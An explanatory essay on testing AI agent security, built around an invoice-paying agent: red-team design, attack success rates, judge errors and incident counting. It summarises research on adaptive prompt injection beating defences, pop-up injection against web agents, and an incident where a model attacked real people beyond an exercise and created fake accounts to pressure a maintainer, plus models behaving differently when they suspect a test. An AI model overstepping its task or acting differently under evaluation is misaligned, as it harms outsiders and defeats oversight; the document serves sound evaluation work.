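Few certifiers claim that certified companies are safe from break-ins, so a break-in at one doesn't by itself show that certification failed. An investigator has to establish whether the weakness existed on the day of the audit, whether it was within the scope, whether the standard required a fix, and whether the assessor saw it. Suppose a certified invoice agent pays a criminal. If the supplier had changed the model the week before, the certifier may have done its job well, and the lesson is to retest agents after such changes. If the testers had seen the same attack succeed and passed the agent anyway, buyers have reason to doubt every certificate those testers have issued.

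A list of such cases, however long, does not give a failure rate. Suppose that a country has 1,000 certified retailers and 200 uncertified ones, and that in one year attackers break into 30 of the certified retailers and 12 of the others. Attackers broke into 3% of the certified retailers and 6% of the uncertified ones, yet certified retailers make up 71% of the victims, which could make certification look useless. Someone who had only the list of 42 victims could not calculate either break-in rate, because the list leaves out the 1,158 retailers that had no break-in.

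## Running a red-team test that can fail the framework

Comparing break-in rates takes years and hundreds of firms. A buyer who has to choose a framework this quarter can instead hire people to attack her own invoice agent, with and without the framework, and count the false payments. Many such tests could never fail the framework, because the attacks are old, the testers give up early, or nobody defined failure beforehand.

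### The design, in order

1. Make two copies of the agent with the same model, instructions, tools and tasks, and install the framework on one of them. Connect both to a dummy bank, so that a successful attack costs nothing.
2. Agree with the supplier on what result would fail the framework. If a rule should block every payment to an unknown account, a single such payment is enough. For a filter, the two sides need to agree on a rate.
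3. Tell the testers how the framework works, including its rules and the wording of any instructions it adds.
4. Fix the testers' budget and write it down. It should state how many people take part, what experience they have, how many emails each may send, and whether they have software that writes attacks for them.
5. Count an attack as successful when the dummy bank receives an order to pay the wrong account.
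6. Run genuine invoices through both copies, and count how many each pays correctly and on time. This catches a framework that stops fraud by blocking everything.

The unprotected copy also shows how good the testers are. If they cannot get a false payment out of that copy, their failure against the protected one is weak evidence about the framework. They need the same budget for each copy, and half of them should start with the protected one, because people get better at these attacks with practice.

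These invented results are for the firm with 400,000 invoices a year:

| | Without the framework | With the framework |
|---|---|---|
| False payments, old attacks from a public collection | 5% | 0% |
| False payments, attacks designed against each copy | 12% | 9% |
| Genuine invoices paid on time | 98% | 91% |

The firm receives 200 hidden instructions a year and loses $20,000 each time one succeeds. The framework saves it $200,000 a year based on the old attacks, or $120,000 based on the new ones. In both cases it also delays another 28,000 genuine invoices a year, which costs $140,000 if each takes $5 of staff time to sort out. The framework is therefore worth buying based on the first row but not the second. Real criminals' results probably fall between the two, but a supplier that reports only the first row leaves out the result that could change the firm's decision.

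### How far old attacks can mislead

Researchers have measured much wider gaps than the one in the table. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 recent defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks (attempts by the user to make a model break its developer's rules). Most of these defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got success rates above 90% against most of the 12.

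Two of the defences change the prompt. One marks which text the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated agent tasks with prepared attacks. The prepared attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained on examples of attacks, adapting the attacks raised their success rate from 2% to 96%.

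The attackers were of four types:

- programs that use a model's internal calculations to work out which changes of wording would help
- a language model that its operators train, by trial and reward, to write better attacks
- a search program that keeps the most promising attacks and varies them
- people, more than 500 of whom joined an online contest

The programs all work in a loop where they try an attack, score how close it came to succeeding, and use the score to write the next one. For each defence, the researchers chose the type of attacker they expected to do best.

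A fixed collection of attacks does not adapt to the framework being tested. The attacks were written against earlier models, and developers often use the same or similar ones to build their defences. A good result may therefore show only that the framework stops attacks it was built to stop. In most applications of machine learning, a system that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful, but an attacker will look for the unfamiliar ones.

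Attacks also succeed more often when the attacker knows how the defence works. One of the 12 defences runs the model a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the second run calls the same tools as the first, the defence flags the material as containing a hidden instruction. A search program given no information about this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and one given full details succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the method secret may therefore give a supplier some protection, but not much.

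These attacks may overstate what an invoice fraudster could do, since a fraudster will not rent a cluster of computers, and some of the programs could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending emails cannot. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power on purpose, to test whether the defences work rather than how much computing it takes to beat them. They argue that a defence that can be beaten with a day of rented computing should not count as secure. Their tests with human attackers address the concern better, because those attackers had limited information and feedback but between them succeeded in every case. The search program succeeded in 69% of the cases where the researchers compared the two.

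The researchers still think filters are worth having, because they stop careless and opportunistic attackers. They warn against ranking the 12 defences by these numbers, because the numbers come from different tests. None of the 12 was a fixed limit on what an agent may do, so the study is not evidence that a rule against paying unknown accounts would fail. Testers should attack such a rule anyway, because the developer may have left a way around it.

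### Defences for web agents

By late 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues had run a similar test on agents that use websites, described in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026). They copied pages from ten real sites and added pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices. Each pop-up's button led to something harmful, such as a false sign-in page or a download, but the address did not appear on the screen. They tested one agent that saw only screenshots and another that also got a list of the page's buttons and links.

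The attacking program had ten tries per page, including the original version. It had a description of the defence and could see how the defence or the agent responded, but had no access to the defence's code. Once it had settled on a page, the researchers ran that page three more times and counted only those runs, so that a single lucky success would not inflate the result.

For the screenshot-only agent, the share of runs in which the attacker got what they wanted was as follows:

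| Defence | Fixed pages | Pages adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | Not reported |
| A detector that looks for suspicious screenshots | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| Examples of careful reasoning added to the agent's instructions | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| A check of each action against the user's task | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| A detector trained to spot malicious pages | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Averaged over all the defences, the adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time against each kind of agent. In most cases the defence had barely reduced the success of the fixed pages, so there was little need to adapt them. But several of the same defences cut success to nearly 0% on an older set of pop-ups, which stated their harmful purpose openly. A supplier could truthfully publish results from that older set while selling a product that gives almost no protection against politely worded pop-ups.

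The test also shows that the measured attack success rate depends on how success is defined. With the screenshot detector in place, the fixed pages led the agent to the attacker's site in 76.7% of the runs that involved one. The agent never clicked or typed anything there, because the detector stopped it first. But some pop-ups started a download at the first click, and these gave the attacker a success in 24.3% of all runs. For an invoice agent, an attack might count as successful when the agent reads the false account number, drafts a payment or sends it, but only sending it loses money.

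The check of each action also disrupted useful work, raising a false alarm on harmless pages in 5 of 60 runs with the screenshot-only agent and in 43 of 60 with the other agent. Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector on their own attack pages. This cut the attackers' success to 0%, but the retrained detector flagged between 39% and 77% of harmless pop-ups. The researchers compare the 0% with the rates for the fixed pages and do not report a new round of adaptive attacks on the retrained detector, so the result is less impressive than it looks.

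Both agents ran on a small open model. Without any defence, the fixed pop-ups worked about nine times in ten. A stronger model might resist many of them, and the defences might then look better or worse. The adapted pages also worked on two other open models, in 84% to 95% of runs on average. None of the tested defences limited the agent to a list of approved websites, a natural step for a cautious firm to try.

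### Two public contests

The largest red-team tests of agents so far have been public contests run by Gray Swan, a security start-up. In the first, held in March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 62,000 successes. Every model failed repeatedly, and participants elicited every behaviour on the organisers' list. When the researchers replayed a selection of the best attacks, most models broke nearly all the rules tested within 10 to 100 tries.

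Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for instructions typed directly to the agent. A session may contain many attempts, so these figures are higher than the success rate per attempt. The gap is another reason to test an invoice agent with attacks sent by email, since attacks typed into a chat window may be less likely to succeed.

The second contest, in 2026, drew the 272,000 attempts that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). These low rates are not evidence of progress since 2025, because the models, the tasks and the definition of success had all changed.

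The rule that the agent's final message must not reveal the attack makes a large difference by itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in about 53% of those cases its final message also passed the organisers' checks:

0.16 × 0.53 ≈ 0.085

For Claude Opus 4.5 the second figure was 23.7%, so its 0.5% implies harmful actions in roughly 2% of attempts. Both calculations are approximate because a few scenarios used only one of the two checks. A firm loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment, although an honest summary may help it get the money back. A buyer who cares about false payments should therefore look at the larger numbers, which estimate how often the agent acts harmfully.

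Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, because the contestants knew more than real attackers usually do. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their protective filters. The bound may not be firm, though, because effort was uneven and the rates average over beginners and experts, so one skilled attacker working alone could well do better. The one-turn limit also excludes a fraudster who sends a harmless email on Monday and refers back to it on Thursday. The researchers ran each attack once, and some successful attacks failed when they tried them again.

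### Why the model has to stay the same

In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the least resistant model as against the most resistant one. Few frameworks are likely to make that much difference, so a change of model can easily hide the framework's effect. The table below combines the results for those two models with a hypothetical framework that halves the success rate of attacks.

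| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the framework | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| With the framework | 4.25% | 0.25% |

A supplier that tests the unprotected agent on the first model and the protected agent on the second can report a 97% reduction, but the same comparison would show a 94% reduction even if the framework did nothing. An honest supplier that used the first model for both tests would report 4.25% and look much worse than a rival that sold a useless framework with the second model.

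A buyer also cannot correct for the model by looking up how capable it is. In both contests, capability was only weakly linked to resistance, and Dziemian and colleagues found that the model's family and training mattered more.

The framework's effect may also differ from one model to the next. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A filter that stops only the simpler attacks would help Qwen3 VL a good deal and add almost nothing to Claude Opus 4.5, which already resists them. So the buyer needs a test on the model she will run, with attacks that can beat that model. Attacks gathered from weaker models could have a 0% success rate with or without the framework.

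After changing models, the buyer needs to rerun the baseline test as well as the test of the protected copy, because the new model might resist the same attacks without the framework.

### Agents that suspect a test

Even a careful comparison will mislead if the agent behaves differently during testing. The best recent evidence on this comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. The agents had internet access, and AISI had turned off some safety filters. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Nine of those were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

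In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. In its written reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) describes a replay of the incident. An agent on a long job periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from it. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. They let the agent carry on from there, with a simulator inventing the results of its actions so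 that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A red team that questions an invoice agent about its payment policy may therefore get perfect answers even if the agent will break that policy.

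The same researchers then wrote 100 new hacking exercises and gave them to eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while three newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether a model reliably acts as intended, in only 2% of runs, and the newer models suspected this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the drop in attempts comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

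GPT-6 Astra poses the opposite problem. In 89% of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. If it attacked because it believed nobody could be hurt, the test exaggerates how often it would attack in a real situation. The researchers still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence, even when the model says it is in a simulation. This seems right, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way about people who turned out to be real.

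Suspicion of this kind seems to be growing. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the newer Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts from an automated audit, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

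Better tests may be possible. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (April 2026), Souly and colleagues built simulated runs that none of the models they tried could reliably tell from real use. But each new generation of models will need a fresh check.

For the invoice agent, the difficulty affects only controls that depend on a model's judgement. Ordinary code that refuses unknown accounts works the same in a test as in normal use. To test the controls that do depend on the model, the buyer can use copies of real mail instead of invented companies, and ask the agent afterwards what it thought the exercise was for, as AISI's researchers did. She can also mix a few test emails into the working agent's normal mail, with any false payment going to an account the firm controls. If these attacks succeed more often than the laboratory ones did, the laboratory figure was too low.

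AISI found that the more realistic a test is, the more damage an agent can do when it misbehaves, and it no longer provides internet access by default in its hacking tests. Using a dummy bank makes it slightly easier for the agent to recognise the test, but few finance directors would allow the test to use a real one.

### Red teaming as a search for faults

The percentage from a red-team test is an unreliable measurement because it changes with the testers' skill and budget, the model, the definition of success and perhaps whether the agent detects the test. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no such test can prove a defence robust. At most, it can "fail to prove that the defense is broken" after people have tried hard to break it.

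A successful attack is much stronger evidence. If an email got the protected agent to pay a false account, the developer can check the logs to see which controls it passed and make changes. This is useful even if nobody knows how often criminals would have thought of that email. In the 2026 contest, 63 successful attacks were slight variations on one template, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Although they count as 63 events in a success rate, a developer would treat them as one fault, and probably an urgent one.

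A list of faults isn't enough to choose between two frameworks, because a long list may only mean that the testers were good. Comparing results with and without the framework helps, since the same people attacked both copies with the same budget. But this comparison is better for ruling a framework out than for estimating its value. A buyer has a strong reason to reject a framework if ten competent testers get false payments through in a week. If they get none through, a group with more time or a new idea might still succeed.

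As with a certificate, she should therefore ask for the list of successful attacks as well as the score. Nasr and colleagues urge developers to attack their own defences and make it easy for outsiders to do so, so a supplier's ban on customer testing is a poor sign. Whoever retests a repair should know what the supplier changed and write new attacks against it.

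## What an attack success rate does and does not show

A 3% attack success rate may mean that 3 in 100 hostile emails led to a false payment. It may also mean that testers attempted 100 different frauds, sent fifty emails for each, and got 3 of the frauds to work. Agents with these two results could differ greatly in how well they resist attack, so a buyer cannot compare the 3% with a rival's 20% without knowing what each supplier counted.

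### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like the result of an opinion poll, and complain that testers seldom say what it estimates. Three choices define the quantity. For the invoice agent they might be:

- the goals, such as getting a payment to a new account or a copy of a customer's invoices
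- the conditions, including what the attackers know, how many emails they may send and which model runs the agent
- the success criterion, which could be drafting a false payment, sending one, or sending one and hiding it from the user

Changing any of these three choices can change the rate even if the framework stays the same. So two rates are comparable only if all three choices match and the testers measured both rates accurately. Chouldechova and colleagues liken ignoring this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

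The name "attack success rate" is misleading because most published rates give the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. A scenario is one goal in one setting, such as getting an agent to pay a new account by hiding the request in an email, and testers may make many tries at it.

Sometimes a test's scenarios do not match the goals they are supposed to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that earlier researchers had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rule on political campaigning. They found that answering would clearly break the rule for only one request. Seven were borderline and two were harmless, so a model could score badly on this test while behaving acceptably.

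### One response against 392

Their main example is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023. GCG takes 500 steps to find a string of characters to add to a harmful request, then collects one response. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. It collects eight responses in each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chooses the most promising of the 392. The published success rates were 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG.

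These figures don't show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack, though it may well be. Even if each response to a request had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 responses would include at least one harmful one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG a similar advantage by counting a success if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps works.

Another experiment tested how much the settings mattered by collecting 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests in each setting. The success rate for single responses stayed near 20% in almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the settings became more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance per response, which can make at least one success in 49 responses likely.

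In another experiment, they took 160 requests from a study of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, unchanged, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times. With the model's output set to be very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others less than 60%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. But the earlier study had allowed only one response to each plain request. Its plain requests therefore succeeded only 31% of the time, which made the jailbreaks look much more impressive.

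A supplier would make the same mistake if it gave its testers 50 tries at each scenario against the unprotected agent but only one against the protected copy.

### From one try to a hundred

An attacker's repeated tries follow the same formula as an agent's repeated steps. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of at least one success is:

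1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, ten tries give a 9.6% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give 63%.

Putting an average success rate into this formula gives the wrong answer if some scenarios are easier to attack than others. The table compares two invented agents that both have an average rate of 1%. Against the first, attacks succeed on 1% of tries in every scenario. Against the second, they succeed on 20% of tries in 5% of the scenarios and never succeed in the rest.

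| Tries at each scenario | Scenarios breached, first agent | Scenarios breached, second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 5% |

Only 5% of the second agent's scenarios can ever be breached, but someone who knew only the average would expect 100 tries at each scenario to breach 63% of them.

That doesn't make the second agent safer. A criminal who finds one of its weak scenarios will keep using it, and 100 emails would then produce about 20 false payments instead of 1. But the second agent is probably easier to repair, because results for each scenario would show its developer where to look.

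Real attack success rates also vary from task to task. An experiment in NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used five malicious tasks, and the average success rate on one try was 57%. If every task had a 57% chance of success on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly succeed. When NIST made 25 tries at each task, the average rose only to 80%, so some tasks must have been much harder than others. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do, from sending a stranger an innocuous email to running a malicious program. The model tested dates from October 2024 and has long been superseded, but an average would still hide these differences today.

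The number of tries can change which of two attacks looks more effective. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One randomly altered letters and capitalization, and the other used a model trained to write attacks. The random attack did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

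A useful report gives the attack success rate for each scenario at several numbers of tries, perhaps 1, 10 and 100. It should give measured rates, not ones calculated from the single-try rate, because real tries are often not independent. A fraudster who reads the agent's reply and rewords the next email may succeed sooner than a calculation that assumes independence would predict.

### When nothing succeeds

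Suppliers like to report that no attack succeeded. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If 300 independent attack attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. For any number of attempts with no successes, the upper limit is roughly three divided by that number. Doctors use this "rule of three" for complications that have not yet occurred. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with a seminal warning that observing no events does not mean there is no risk. For the firm that receives 200 hidden instructions a year and loses $20,000 to each success, a 1% rate would mean two frauds and $40,000 in losses a year.

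The limit applies only to attacks like those tested. If all 300 attempts used text hidden in emails, the limit doesn't cover attacks that use attachments.

The limit is also too low if the tries are related. Suppose the 300 tries were ten wordings of each of 30 scenarios, and the wording made no difference. The testers would have only 30 results, which allow a rate of up to 9.5%. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports that an agent never broke a certain rule in 456 runs. But the runs covered only 114 tasks, so the paper gives a limit of 2.6%, not the 0.66% that 456 independent runs would support. A record of no violations also means little if the rule describes the wrong thing. The same agent never broke a rule about checking usage before refuelling, although in one run it took the reading and then refuelled despite what it showed.

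Repeating the same attack scenarios reveals little about how often attacks would succeed in other scenarios. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes performance on a fixed set of test questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. Repeating each question can measure the first very precisely, but testers need more questions to learn much about the second.

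Finding no successful attacks after one try at each scenario can be especially misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model once each, and a judging model counted no successes. When they repeated each request 100 times, unchanged, the same judge found at least one success for half of the requests. An informal check by hand put that share at about 42%.

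How much a test with no successful attacks should change a buyer's mind depends on which success rates she is comparing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) illustrates this with pairs of possible rates, one half the other. If she is unsure whether attacks succeed 1% or 0.5% of the time, 520 failed attacks in a row are about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is strong evidence for it. If she is choosing between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate. Whether she needs to tell such low rates apart depends on her exposure. At 200 attempts a year, a rate of 0.1% means an average of one fraud every five years, which she may find acceptable.

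Skilled testers can provide the same evidence with far fewer tries. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign of attacks beats a weak system 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign is nine times as likely against the strong system as against the weak one. If the testers would beat both systems 90% of the time, their failure would be no evidence either way.

### When the judge is wrong

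All of these calculations assume that someone has counted the successes correctly. In many tests, a language model acts as judge, reading each response and deciding whether the attack worked. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and the judge catches 90% of real successes but wrongly flags 2% of failures. It will report:

0.90 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, or about 2.9%

More than two thirds of the reported successes are false alarms. If a framework then cuts the true rate by 90%, from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate falls by only just over a quarter, to 2.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same pattern in content moderation, where false alarms distort the measured rate more than missed cases do when violations are rare.

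False alarms also build up over repeated tries. With 50 independent responses per scenario and a 2% false-alarm rate, the judge would flag at least one response in 64% of scenarios even if no attack worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an audit of 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, human labellers found only 1,437 harmful, or 22% (the paper appears to swap the percentages for harmful and harmless). Such errors most inflated the success rates of attacks that sampled many responses.

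Changing the judge can move an attack from the top of a ranking to the bottom. One of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tested translates harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success gave this attack a 96.0% success rate, the highest of the eight attacks. A language model with detailed scoring instructions gave it 2.7%, the lowest. On one of the three models attacked, 31 of the 50 responses selected for scoring only translated the request back into English.

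Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of each system's responses correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it reports success rates of 60% and 46%. A framework that changes how an agent words its replies could cause this kind of difference without making the agent safer.

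If people label a sample of responses, testers can estimate the judge's errors and correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (share of real successes caught − false-alarm rate)

For the judge above, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. But if the testers had estimated the false-alarm rate as 2.5% instead of 2%, they would have gotten 0.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak.

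A judge that misses most successful attacks can also report an attack success rate of 0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle transactions for real customers, concludes that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless people have independently checked some of the results.

For the invoice agent, testers can avoid most of this trouble by counting the payment orders that reach the dummy bank. They need a judge only for questions such as whether the agent's summary hid the payment, and a person can read a few hundred summaries.

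### Forecasting rare failures

A supplier whose framework protects thousands of firms may have to worry about attacks that succeed once in 100,000 tries. Ruling out a rate that high would take about 300,000 independent tests without a single successful attack, so researchers have looked for ways to predict rare failures from far fewer tests.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that some harmless-looking results are closer to failure than others. One request may have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer and another a 1 in a billion chance, although both drew a refusal in the test. Their method has three steps:

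1. Estimate this chance for every request in the test, either from the model's own word probabilities or by collecting many responses.
2. Take the ten requests with the highest chances, and fit a line that relates those chances, on a suitable scale, to how rare such requests are.
3. Extend the line to predict the worst request in a much larger number.

Sets of 900 requests were used to forecast the highest chance among 90,000. For requests that sought dangerous information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to tell a remote danger from a pressing one, but too rough to price insurance. Across a wider set of trials on the worst request, including some that used only 100 requests, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

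Jones and colleagues only made forecasts for sets of requests up to a thousand times larger than the ones they started with, and the larger sets always contained the same kinds of request. They did not test attackers who adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that such forecasts tend to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input that the test lacked. A forecast based on ordinary invoice emails could therefore miss the danger from a new kind of attachment, which is the sort of thing a fraudster would look for.

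Feng and colleagues forecast the effect of more tries at the same requests by fitting a smooth curve to the spread of success rates across all 159 requests. The curve allows for small chances of success that 100 tries may not reveal. Their predictions for 1,000 tries were off by 1.7 percentage points on average. The obvious method, which puts each request's success rate in 100 tries into the repeated-try formula, was off by 12 points. Its forecasts are too low because it treats a request with no success in 100 tries as one that will never succeed.

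The curve was validated on three attacks, two models and two judges, and it may not fit other attacks. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that it did not fit a different set of results, in which some requests succeeded on almost every try and many never succeeded in 100 tries.

Other researchers try to measure rare failures with less testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) adjusts a model's internal calculations to create an unsafe version that fails more often, then uses that version's failures to estimate the original's failure rate. A buyer who rents a closed model could not do this. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often extreme use of computing resources occurs in ten open models and two leading commercial ones.

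These methods could help a supplier estimate what would happen if criminals sent many more emails like those in its test. The validation described here doesn't cover payments by an agent that reads email, or attackers who invent new attacks, so a forecast is a poor reason to skip adaptive testing.

### Two frameworks in the wrong order

Suppose a buyer is choosing between two security frameworks for her invoice agent. Framework A's supplier reports an attack success rate of 3%, and Framework B's reports 20%. She asks what they counted. A's supplier says that in 3% of single tries, the agent sent a false payment and did not mention it in its summary. B's supplier says that in 20% of scenarios, the agent drafted a false payment at least once in 25 tries.

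She has the same testers attack both frameworks, and the agent with neither, using one model and the same 100 scenarios. They make 25 tries at each scenario, and count a success when the dummy bank receives an order to pay the wrong account. The results, like the offers, are invented:

| | No framework | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate in the supplier's advertisement | – | 3% | 20% |
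| Successful tries, out of 2,500 | 250 (10%) | 150 (6%) | 25 (1%) |
| Scenarios breached at least once, out of 100 | 70 | 55 | 12 |
| Successes in the weakest scenario, out of 25 | 14 | 10 | 4 |

Framework B is better on every matched measure. A's 3% attack success rate excluded half of the false payments because the agent had mentioned them, and it was measured with only one try per scenario. B's 20% included drafts that never reached the bank. The difference is also too large to be luck. If the 100 scenarios are a fair sample of similar ones, 25 tries would probably breach between 45% and 65% of such scenarios under A, and between 6% and 20% under B.

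At 200 attempts a year and $20,000 for each success, the expected loss is $400,000 with no framework, $240,000 with A and $40,000 with B. These figures assume that criminals spread their attempts across scenarios as the testers did. If every attempt used B's weakest scenario, 16% would succeed and the expected loss would be $640,000. The buyer should get that scenario fixed before she relies on the $40,000 estimate.

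To let a buyer make this comparison without repeating the whole test, a supplier's report has to disclose:

- what counted as a success, and whether a bank record, a person or a model decided
- how often the judge was wrong, measured separately for each system in the comparison
- whether the percentage refers to tries or scenarios
- how many tries the attackers had at each scenario, and when they stopped
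- the results for each scenario, at several numbers of tries
- how the testers chose the scenarios, and which ones are variations of each other
- the result without the framework, using the same model, settings and number of tries
- what the attackers knew, and what time and software they had
- the number of tests behind every percentage, and a range for the true rate even where the result was zero

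## Counting incidents involving agents

Testers choose how many attacks to send and when to stop, so a buyer cannot learn from a test alone how often her agent will pay a criminal in ordinary use. She needs an incident rate, which requires defining an incident, counting all incidents or a known share of them, and dividing by the exposure. Crediting a framework with a low rate also requires measuring the same rate for similar agents without it.

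*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. This includes a false payment but excludes a hidden instruction that a filter blocks. Counting incidents also requires a rule for what counts as one, because a single attack can involve many agents and actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mission Local reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, and KQED reports that they carried out more than 17,000 automated actions. The attack could therefore be recorded as one incident, as about 700 if each agent is counted, or as more than 17,000 if each action is counted.

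Exposure is just as hard to define. One firm may run a single agent that handles 400,000 invoices a year, while another splits the same work among forty agents. If each firm makes ten false payments a year, the first has 10 incidents per agent-year and the second has 0.25, though both make one false payment per 40,000 invoices. Payments are the better measure of exposure for an invoice agent, but outsiders can more easily find out how many agents a firm runs.

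### What the public databases count

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm from the news and from volunteers. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 entries between May and July 2026, up 37% from 108 between November and January. Atherton warns against reading such numbers as the frequency of incidents, because they partly reflect what the editors were researching. For example, reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search back through the local news. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, so that search could account for more than a third of the increase.

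Only 11 of the 148 entries are in the group for agents and cybersecurity. In one, which resembles the invoice fraud, a trading bot reportedly transferred $200,000 in tokens after someone sent it a prompt in Morse code. Another involves phishing sites that people allegedly built with Google's Gemini, which is a crime committed with AI but not an agent going wrong.

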